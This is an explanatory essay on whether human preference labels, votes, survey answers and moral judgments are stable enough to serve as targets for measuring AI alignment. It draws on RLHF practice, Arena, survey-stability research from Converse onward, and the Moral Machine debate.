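# Are human judgments stable enough to measure AI alignment against?

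## How human judgments become the standard for alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with what people want or value. Measuring alignment requires a standard to compare a system with. Researchers can't observe people's values directly, so they ask questions, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, how harmful a request is, or how much someone trusts their parliament. An alignment score measures how closely the system's behaviour matches the replies. The replies are the score's target, meaning the human judgments that count as correct.

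Measuring alignment against human judgments works if people would give much the same answers when asked again. Since the 1960s, psychologists and survey researchers have found that people often would not. Whether this undermines a particular alignment score depends on the kind of judgment it uses and why the answers changed.

### Where the targets come from

Preference labels influence AI systems more directly than other human judgments do, because developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert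 describes preferences as what developers "reach for when there is no right answer", for instance when deciding which of two poems is better.

The labels take several forms. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer. Other interfaces allow a tie, or collect only a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected", so a faint preference counts as much as a strong one. Some pairs don't start from a human comparison. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, learned from 82,000 pairs, of which about 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, a human-annotated dataset. For part of the rest, the developers had a stronger model write a deliberately bad answer and paired it with a good answer from a weaker model.

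Public leaderboards measure models against human votes. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. In July it added AutoEval scores, automatic ratings that stand in while a model accumulates human votes.

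Other researchers borrow their target from opinion surveys. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. For one person and one question,

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of answer options}}$$

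If the person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaged over people and questions, the ten models scored between about 0.58 and 0.75. (The formula is a generous one. A person and a model at opposite ends of a five-point scale still get 0.2.)

Harm ratings similarly serve as a standard for safety. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, which gave 15,000 ratings. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children marked the top. Between those anchors, raters followed their own values. A safety model is then scored on how well it predicts their ratings.

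Human labels are also used to check evaluations graded by AI. Having people grade thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often give the job to a language model, an "AI judge", and compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. They usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators agreed with each other about equally well. Agreement was lower in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies what models do when a user disputes their claims. On one four-way distinction, the judge matched a human expert with a kappa of 0.52, and two human experts matched each other at 0.54. The judge did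 nearly as well as a person, but neither figure is high. People's inconsistency limits how high any such figure can go, and researchers call this limit the noise ceiling.

The standard can also depend on which person sets it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, acting as judge, agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The two annotators labelled different claims, so differences between them don't explain the whole gap, but part of it seems to come from borderline claims that one annotator accepted and the stricter judge flagged. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that such items often have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions.

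### What a score takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind RLHF: the person has a preference about the answer in question, the labelling task captures that preference, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. Their argument is about training, but leaderboards and survey-based scores need much the same assumptions. Most of the recent debate has been about aggregation, with critics objecting that averaging erases legitimate differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should check that the responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. They grant that many labelling tasks probably pass this check, especially when one answer is plainly better than the other. Problems arise with value-laden or ambiguous judgments, which are common in alignment research.

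Two older ideas from measurement theory, reliability and construct validity, help in assessing human judgments as a standard. Reliability is repeatability. Its most common form, test–retest reliability, is how closely the same people's answers to the same question agree on two occasions. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the construct, which is the thing the measure is supposed to capture, such as helpfulness, harm or a population's values. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly.

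Labels can be reliable without measuring what the developer wants to know. Suppose an annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative". A user writes that their dog died this morning; answer A explains how to arrange a cremation and answer B offers comfort. The annotator picks A today, next week and next month, so test–retest reliability is perfect. But if the developer wanted to know which answer would console the user, all three labels are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues, who use the same reading of "helpful" as their example, note that no consistency check will catch this. Measurement invariance, the condition that a question means the same thing to all the groups who answer it, has failed here.

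Arena tells visitors in its *FAQ* that more votes make its leaderboard more reliable and representative. More votes do reduce random error, but they don't make self-selected visitors resemble the public or show whether the answers visitors like are true. In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with labels for factual accuracy, which carry 25% of the weight by default, so it evidently recognizes the second problem. Many benchmarks have worse problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

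### From comparisons to scores

Reward models and Arena's ranking both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a single score r and derives the odds of winning from the difference between scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, so A should win 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, of their comparisons. If B also leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should win about 88% of theirs. The model cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

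It also cannot distinguish between very different situations. A 73% win rate could mean that 73 people in 100 always choose A. It could mean that everybody wavers and chooses A about three times in four. Or 100% of people might choose A under one wording of the question and 46% under another, with half the labels collected under each. All three give the same difference of 1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on, but they object that models of this family don't distinguish such a person from one who has no preference, or from one whose answers follow the order in which the options appear.

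Lambert goes further and argues that essentially none of the conditions of the theorem classically used to justify reducing preferences to one number hold in RLHF. The theorem, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s, requires, among other things, that a person can rank any two options and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert thinks the conditions fail because preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions. That seems too strong as a claim about every label, since many comparisons are between a good answer and a bad one. The evidence for the milder claim, that how people are asked can decide their answer, is much older than language models.

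### Preferences made on the spot

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between a program under which 400 people would die and a program with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

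The programs are the same in both versions. Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same facts differently changes people's answers. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment didn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of such students would have to pick the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. With a split that large, the question of what people prefer has no answer until someone specifies the wording.

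Changing the method of asking can also reverse a single person's preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. A typical pair had a safe bet, with a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

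Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain this, using a model in which choosing and pricing reflect the same true preferences, with one rate of random error for each task. No values of the model's three unknowns fit the data. The model's closest fit requires the two kinds of mismatch to be equally common, but in 42.5% of cases students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher, while in 3.1% they did the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic favour the explanation that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little, whereas people who choose compare the bets feature by feature and give more weight to the odds.

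People still reversed their preferences when they bet real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, moved the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players staked their own cash, mostly at 5 or 10 cents a chip. Among bets with positive expected value, players chose the safe one 229 times and then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect and, according to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), finally succeeded in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent, but a visitor who votes on Arena faces no penalty for contradicting an earlier vote.

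In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times out of three, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question alone would have shown a clear and stable preference, but the two preferences contradict each other. After being shown how trading on these answers would lose 149 points per round, the student agreed that the pattern "ain't so good" but still preferred the safe bet.

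Slovic takes results like these as evidence that preferences are constructed. In his view, people often have no finished ranking to look up, so they form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. He illustrates this with a joke from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Constructed preferences are like the third umpire's calls, because they don't exist until the person answers.

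### Why an answer changes

If an annotator prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Friday, the simplest explanation is a random error, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention, with no change in preference. More data reliably fixes only this kind of instability, because the errors fall in both directions and mostly cancel out in a large enough sample.

The annotator may instead have had no opinion on either day. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 found only weak correlations between people's answers at different times. Averaging these answers can't recover an opinion that doesn't exist, but the average still looks like a finding. For example, a hundred people choosing at random between two answers produce roughly the same 50–50 split as two groups of fifty with firm, opposing views.

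Sensitivity to context occurs when an annotator has preferences, probably several, and the wording, response format or previous item determines which of them shapes the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a non-attitude by the content being rated: a routine greeting gives an annotator almost nothing to have a preference about, while a chatbot's neutral reply to a controversial question can reasonably seem either balanced or evasive to the same annotator. In practice the two overlap. Context-sensitive answers shift in a predictable direction when the context changes and may not shift at all when it stays the same. Collecting more labels under one wording then gives a more precise estimate of what people say under that wording.

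Finally, the annotator may have changed their mind after learning something or thinking it over. In that case both answers were right when given, and the remedy is to collect new labels. A single repeat on Friday could not have shown the annotator's employer whether the change was real or a passing effect of context. One way to find out is to wait and ask again. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then drifted back, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

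## What opinion surveys found when questions were repeated or reworded

Between 1956 and 1960, University of Michigan interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used these interviews to test whether the opinions of people who pay little attention to politics make sense to them, even if those opinions look jumbled to an outsider. If so, their answers should have stayed much the same, but on a typical question about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

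People's identification as Democrats or Republicans was far more stable than any of their policy opinions. Of those opinions, views on school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans were among the most stable, and views on foreign aid were less stable. Answers were least stable on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions, but he inferred this from their votes on bills rather than from repeated interviews.

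### Guessing, or something that looks like it

Converse suspected guessing because, across the policy questions, people's 1956 answers generally predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors. On the power-and-housing question, for example, the correlation between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24. Under the simplest model of drift, correlations multiply, so over four years it should have fallen to about 0.24 × 0.24, or 0.06.

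Converse proposed a "black and white" model to explain this, in which some people have a firm opinion and never change it, and everyone else answers at random every time. Random answers don't predict later ones, so the correlation depends only on the relative sizes of the two groups and is the same after two years as after four.

Converse then tested the model on the power-and-housing question. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should have zero correlation. Those who didn't switch are a mixture of people with firm opinions and guessers who happened to repeat themselves. The model fixes the proportions of that mixture, which gives a predicted correlation of 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for the switchers and 0.49 for the rest. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this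 question.

Converse had picked this question because it seemed the most likely to fit his model. The others fit less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. He also checked whether the questions themselves caused the instability by looking at people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that topic were much more stable than those of the public as a whole and began to approach the stability of party loyalty. Converse concluded that the questions were reliable enough for people who already cared about the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply his argument to AI training data, summarize him as finding that people gave "essentially random answers" months apart. That is too strong, because his model includes a group whose answers never change. The interviews were also about two years apart.

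Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in Converse's data to the questions rather than the respondents. Someone with a fixed opinion still has to fit it to a vague statement and a few response categories, and may do so differently each time. Achen estimated that this measurement error accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which counts against a sharp divide between people with opinions and people without. He pointed out that Converse had needed to rewrite the questions for members of Congress because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

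A textbook correction, simpler than Achen's own, shows how the same data can support both views. Let ρ be the reliability of the question, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the true stability of opinion between successive interviews. The observed correlations are then

$$r_{12} = \rho s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho s_{12}s_{23}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

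If all three correlations are 0.24, then ρ is 0.24 and both stabilities are 1. On this reading, nobody's opinion changed, and the question measured their opinions very poorly.

Converse's test on the switchers doesn't settle the matter. If each person has a fixed probability of saying "yes", someone who switches is as likely to go from yes to no as from no to yes. The direction of the switch then doesn't help predict their 1960 answer, so the correlation among switchers is again zero. For a question that divides people evenly, the prediction for everyone else is also the same as Converse's. Converse was right that the data could be explained without people who lean 60% or 80% one way, but the data don't rule such people out.

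### Mixed feelings

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) thought that both sides had misdescribed what happens in people's minds. They complained that "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variation. Answers were clearly unstable. In a 1980 panel, when people were asked the same questions six months apart about relations with Russia and the level of government services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so by chance.

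In Zaller and Feldman's theory, most people hold reasons for both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, people average over whichever reasons come to mind. Which ones do is partly luck, but reasons they have thought about recently are more likely to come up. Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who, in May 1987, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher may have held both views all along.

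Someone who answers from whichever reason comes to mind first can look almost exactly like a guesser. Suppose six of a person's ten reasons favor more spending and four oppose it. Asked twice, they will give the same answer only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a guesser. Over a hundred interviews, though, their 60–40 lean would show up, whereas a guesser has no lean.

Zaller and Feldman looked for these mixed feelings directly in a 1987 survey with two rounds of interviews. Some respondents answered a question and then immediately described what had gone through their minds. Others discussed the main ideas in the question before answering. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of the first group expressed some conflict, compared with roughly 75% of the second. People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at an average of about 0.70 when the remarks came afterwards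 and 0.40 when they came before. The higher correlation may partly reflect people defending the answer they had just given. Still, this much conflict is hard to reconcile with a public made up only of firm believers and guessers.

### What averaging can and can't fix

In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder revived the measurement-error view by combining answers to many questions on the same broad policy area. People's average scores were much more stable than their answers to single questions.

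This is what one would expect if each answer contains some opinion and some random error. Suppose a share ρ of the variance in each answer reflects the opinion. Adding up k answers multiplies the opinion's variance by k², because the opinion pushes every answer in the same direction. It multiplies the error's variance only by k, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the total is therefore

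$$\rho_k = \frac{k^2\rho}{k^2\rho + k(1-\rho)} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If one question has a reliability of 0.45, four should reach 1.8/2.35, or 0.77, and ten should reach 0.89.

Combining real survey questions raises the correlation less than the formula predicts. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, combined questions on economic policy from American and British panels. On average, the correlation between interviews was 0.45 for a single question and 0.62 for a four-question scale, well short of the predicted 0.77. The formula assumes that all the questions measure one opinion equally well, but views on taxing the rich and on public health insurance are related, not identical. Using the formula to predict correlations over time also assumes that the opinion doesn't change.

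Freeder and colleagues' more basic objection was that averaging cancels random variation wherever it comes from, so a stable average doesn't show that the questions caused the variation. To find the source, they separated people by whether they knew which party or candidate stood to the left of the other on each issue. On the four-question scales, the average correlation over time was 0.82 for people who got all four right in both interviews and 0.34 for people who got none right, even though the researchers had averaged both groups' answers in the same way. If vague wording were the main problem, it should have affected both groups.

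The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it, so age or general attentiveness can't explain the result. Freeder and colleagues don't settle whether people adopt their party's position or learn the parties' positions because they already care about the issue. They estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Even people who didn't know where the parties stood had moderately stable opinions on abortion and on busing to desegregate schools.

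This seems to measure something real about the respondents, though a defender of Achen could reply that knowing the party positions may make a vague question clear. More recent work doesn't settle the dispute. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* finds that, on average, 76% of the variance in answers to issue questions is valid and 23% is random error. That average could mean that everyone is slightly inconsistent, or that most people are steady and a minority guesses.

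### Changing the question

Rewording can push many people's answers in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove such a shift. In 1941 the researcher Donald Rugg compared asking whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy with asking whether it should forbid them. Far more people were willing to "not allow" the speeches than to "forbid" them, as Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* recounts, even though the two answers ought to mean the same thing.

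Based on later experiments, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* proposes that people translate similar attitudes into answers differently for the two questions, which could explain the results even if people had a settled view about such speeches. Someone who mildly dislikes the speeches may find "forbid" too harsh and "allow" too approving, and so say no to both questions. A pollster would then count the same attitude as tolerant when the question uses "forbid" and intolerant when it uses "allow". In that case the survey may still rank people correctly from most to least tolerant, but the percentage who "support free speech" depends on the verb.

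The effect of a word can also vary by country. In 1981 Schuman and Presser showed that including the word "freedom" in a question made Americans more willing to allow a speech against religion. An international team repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries, as reported in the University of Mannheim's *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* The effect appeared again in the United States and in four of the other ten. Asking the same question in every country therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

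Earlier questions also affect answers. Stark and colleagues describe a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. Among people who had first been asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%. Most people favored letting American reporters into Russia, and they presumably then found it awkward to refuse the same in return. Zaller and Feldman's theory easily explains this shift, because the first question brings fairness to mind. Guessing alone is harder to reconcile with the result, since guessers would not move 36 points in one direction without some cue. According to the research that Zaller and Feldman review, such effects are not limited to people who know little about politics.

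How many people say they have no opinion, an option meant to prevent meaningless answers, depends on how the interviewer offers it. Hippler and Schwarz (1988), in *"No opinion"-filters*, surveyed 336 adults in Mannheim by telephone about whether horror videos harm teenagers. When the interviewer asked only that question, 3% volunteered that they had no opinion. The figure was 7% when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion, and 25% when the interviewer first asked whether they had thought much about the issue.

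The interviewer then asked everyone for an answer anyway, and all those who had just said they had no opinion gave one. Hippler and Schwarz suspect that the more strongly worded question discourages people from offering an opinion by suggesting that hard questions will follow. In a related experiment, American students who saw a strongly worded version expected about seven follow-up questions, while those who saw no such question expected about two.

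The reluctant answers don't look like random picks from the four options, although there were only 35 of them, so any conclusion is tentative. Only one person chose "not at all harmful", whereas guesses spread evenly across the options would have produced about nine. In the reluctant group, 29% called the videos "very harmful", compared with 56% of everyone else. If a quarter of a survey's sample resembled the reluctant group, screening those people out would put the "very harmful" figure at 56%, while pressing everyone for an answer would put it at about 49%. Neither figure is obviously right, because leaving people out removes some guesses and probably some opinions too.

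### When a survey becomes the answer key

Two datasets from 2023, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, use opinion polls to test language models. Researchers give a model a survey question with its answer options and compare how often it favors each option with the share of respondents who chose it. OpinionQA uses Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and allows comparisons with demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA draws on surveys from many countries, so researchers can compare a model with a whole country.

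The approach is still in wide use. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review work available up to October 2026 and call this goal "distributional pluralism". Their table has 18 entries for it, ten of which compare models with countries or regions. They write the goal as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who give that answer. They note that researchers can only estimate the human share, so the target is uncertain. The wording experiments raise a further difficulty, which a larger sample can't fix. The human share is tied to x, the question as asked, but people tend to drop the x when they report the result as a match with "Americans' opinions".

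Comparing a model with the share of people who give each answer reduces the effect of random wavering, because individual changes mostly cancel out. Achen noted that the overall distribution of answers to each of Converse's questions was nearly the same in all three interviews. Scores that compare a model with one respondent at a time, like the one Wightman and colleagues used with the European Social Survey, are more affected by individual wavering. But a stable share can still include many guesses, and a model that reproduces the share gets credit for reproducing those too.

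Models' answers also vary, which is a separate problem. Asking a model each question repeatedly, as Wightman and colleagues did, gives a more stable measure of its answers but has no effect on the human answers, which may come from a single interview that used one wording.

The 1948 experiment shows how much the choice of human answers can matter. One simple score, based on a measure of distance that Wu and Bodhwani use in an example, is

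$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P_M(y) - P_H(y)|$$

For a question with two answers, this is 1 minus the gap between the model's "yes" share and the public's. Of four imaginary models, three give a fixed share of "yes" answers whatever comes before the question, and the fourth's share shifts with the earlier question as the public's did.

| Model's "yes" share | Score when the public says 37% | Score when the public says 73% |
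|---|---:|---:|
| Always 40% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Always 55% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Always 70% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 37%, rising to 73% after the earlier question | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first model scores 0.30 higher or lower than the third, depending on which half of the 1948 sample is the target. Averaging each model's two scores doesn't help to choose between them, because every model with a fixed share between 37% and 73% averages 0.82. The fourth model has the least consistent answers and the best scores. Whether that makes it the best aligned depends on its purpose. A model used to simulate a survey should shift its answers as people do, but one used to advise on press freedom probably shouldn't.

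Most wording changes have smaller effects than this one, and a benchmark averages over many questions. With this score, changing the human answers can change a model's result on a question by at most the distance between the two sets of human answers, which is 0.36 here. If a tenth of the questions in a benchmark had shifts that large and the rest had none, the overall score would change by at most 0.036. That could reorder models with similar scores, but it couldn't turn a poor match into a good one. Comparisons between countries are more sensitive to wording, because a change may affect answers in some countries and not others. Rewording the "freedom" question could make a model appear closer to Americans, or further from them, without changing its match with a country where the word had no effect.

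## The Moral Machine and the missing option to treat people equally

A question can also leave out the answer that most people would give. A forced choice offers two options but not "neither" or "treat them alike", so anyone who wants equal treatment has to pick a side. The best-known dispute over such a question is about the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should kill if it couldn't save everyone.

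Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Their site, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors two pictures of what a car with failed brakes could do. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. They could leave the site, but they couldn't tell the car to choose at random or to ignore who the people were.

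Each session had 13 crashes. Twelve compared groups that differed in one main respect: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status, with two crashes for each. The thirteenth was entirely random. The software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine attributes allow about 26 million different crashes. Hardly any visitor would have seen the same crash twice, so the data can't show whether people repeat their answers. Researchers have tested this with questions about kidney allocation.

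### How clicks become weights

To find out how much each attribute mattered, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method for separating the influence of several features that people judge together. For age, the calculation starts by splitting every crash into its two groups and recording a 1 for the group that the visitor spared and a 0 for the group that died. It then compares how often visitors spared young groups with how often they spared elderly ones. The weight for age is the difference:

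$$w_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly})$$

Because of random assignment, young groups rode in the car, stood in its path or crossed illegally about as often as elderly groups did, so those circumstances can't explain why visitors spared the young more often. Where the software hadn't shown every combination equally often, the researchers reweighted the data. The weight given to an attribute is called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the attribute made no systematic difference (*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2025).

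Each crash spares one group and kills the other, so a weight can be converted into a share of decisions. If visitors spare the young in a share p of the crashes that set young against old, they spare the elderly in 1 − p, and the weight is the difference, 2p − 1. The weight for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time. The smallest weight was 0.06, which means that visitors chose staying on course over swerving 53% of the time. With so many clicks, the estimates are very precise, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age. They assume that the crashes people have just seen don't affect how they judge the next one, an assumption the team could only partly test.

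Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences, in descending order, for sparing people crossing legally, people of high status, the fit, women and pedestrians, and for keeping the car on course. Awad and colleagues noted that the preference for the young conflicts with a German ethics commission's rule that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features. They didn't ask policymakers to follow visitors' preferences, and they warned that the self-selected visitors might not represent their countries. But they predicted a "strong backlash" if a car sacrificed children.

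### Adding a third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that people don't want self-driving cars to consider gender, age or status at all, and that the Moral Machine was poorly suited to detecting this. Their first study used quasi-representative samples from the United States and Britain, with 2,352 people remaining after attention checks. Each question covered one attribute. One group of 1,129 people had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 people could also choose to treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of the second group chose to treat men and women equally.

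These percentages don't contradict each other. Someone can want cars to ignore gender and still save the woman if made to choose. If the two groups were alike, at least 85.6% of people would give both answers (87.7 + 97.9 − 100). In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, only the wording differed between groups. Here, one group had an extra option, and nearly everyone in that group chose it. The forced answers may be sincere, and people might well repeat them next month, but it would be a mistake to read them as support for cars that favour women.

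Treating both groups equally was the most common answer for seven of the eight attributes in the study, which left out pets. About 80% chose to treat children and the elderly equally. The exception was the number of lives, where most people presumably saw a good reason to treat the groups differently.

Bigman and Gray recognized that people might like the equality option only because it didn't mention killing, so in Study 2 they gave 843 Americans a blunter version, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted cars to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

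In Study 3, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. 89.9% chose the first car. This design doesn't depend on the wording of a third option, but it still forces a choice between two packages, and neither suits someone who wants cars to spare children but not to favour executives.

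Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that makes visitors choose between Black and white people. They argue that the choices might well reveal a racial bias, but that this wouldn't mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's creators

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad and colleagues accepted that visitors had no way to state a preference for equality, but pointed out that they could still act on one. Every crash varied in at least two respects, so a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could decide by something else, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last, but it ranked third.

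That is a fair point, but it probably underestimates how much more often people choose an answer when it is offered to them. In Hippler and Schwarz's survey, too, many more people said they had no opinion when the interviewer had already mentioned that option. A Moral Machine visitor who wanted to treat people equally had to think of the equality rule unprompted and then follow it for a whole session.

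In their reply, Awad and colleagues also object to the wording in Study 1. The two unequal options use the word "kill", but the equal option does not, though it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They observe that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions between Study 1 and Study 2, which used blunter wording. Study 2 also used a convenience sample from an American online panel, so the wording may not explain the whole fall. The objection hardly affects the result for gender, where support for equality fell by 5.3 points and stayed above 90%. It matters a great deal for lawfulness, where the most common answer changed from equality to sparing the law-abiding.

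The strongest part of the reply is new data. After a session, visitors who agreed to "help us better understand" their decisions saw a page with one slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could leave it in the middle if they wanted equal treatment. Of the 585,531 people in this dataset, most favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, as the clicks had suggested. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving, all of which had small weights. The sliders clearly conflicted with the clicks only on social status, where visitors' clicks favoured people of high status but they chose equal treatment on the slider.

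The slider results call for caution because these visitors had opted in from an already self-selected audience, and because the sliders didn't start in the middle. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference based on that visitor's own clicks, so anyone who had mostly saved the young found the age slider already on the side of the young. People often adjust too little from a starting point, which is how Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the high prices their students put on long shots. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, and the pattern was the same when Awad and colleagues counted only the sliders each person had moved, but people may still not have moved them far enough. The starting positions can't explain the result for status, where people moved away from their clicks, so the sliders are most convincing where they disagree with the original data.

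It is also unclear what the sliders measured. According to the reply, they showed how important each attribute should be, but according to the original paper, they showed how important visitors thought each attribute had been in their own decisions. A visitor who had saved the young 12 times could truthfully report that age had mattered without wanting a law about it.

| Attribute | Moral Machine clicks | Questions with an equality option | Sliders |
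|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more, strongly | Equality not the most common answer | Save more |
| Age | Save the young, strongly (0.49) | About 80% for equality in Study 1 | Save the young |
| Lawfulness | Save the lawful | Equality in Study 1, but 53.1% for the lawful in Study 2 | Save the lawful |
| Status | Save high status | 84.7% for equality in Study 2 | Equality |
| Gender | Save women, weakly | 97.9% for equality, then 92.6% | Equality |

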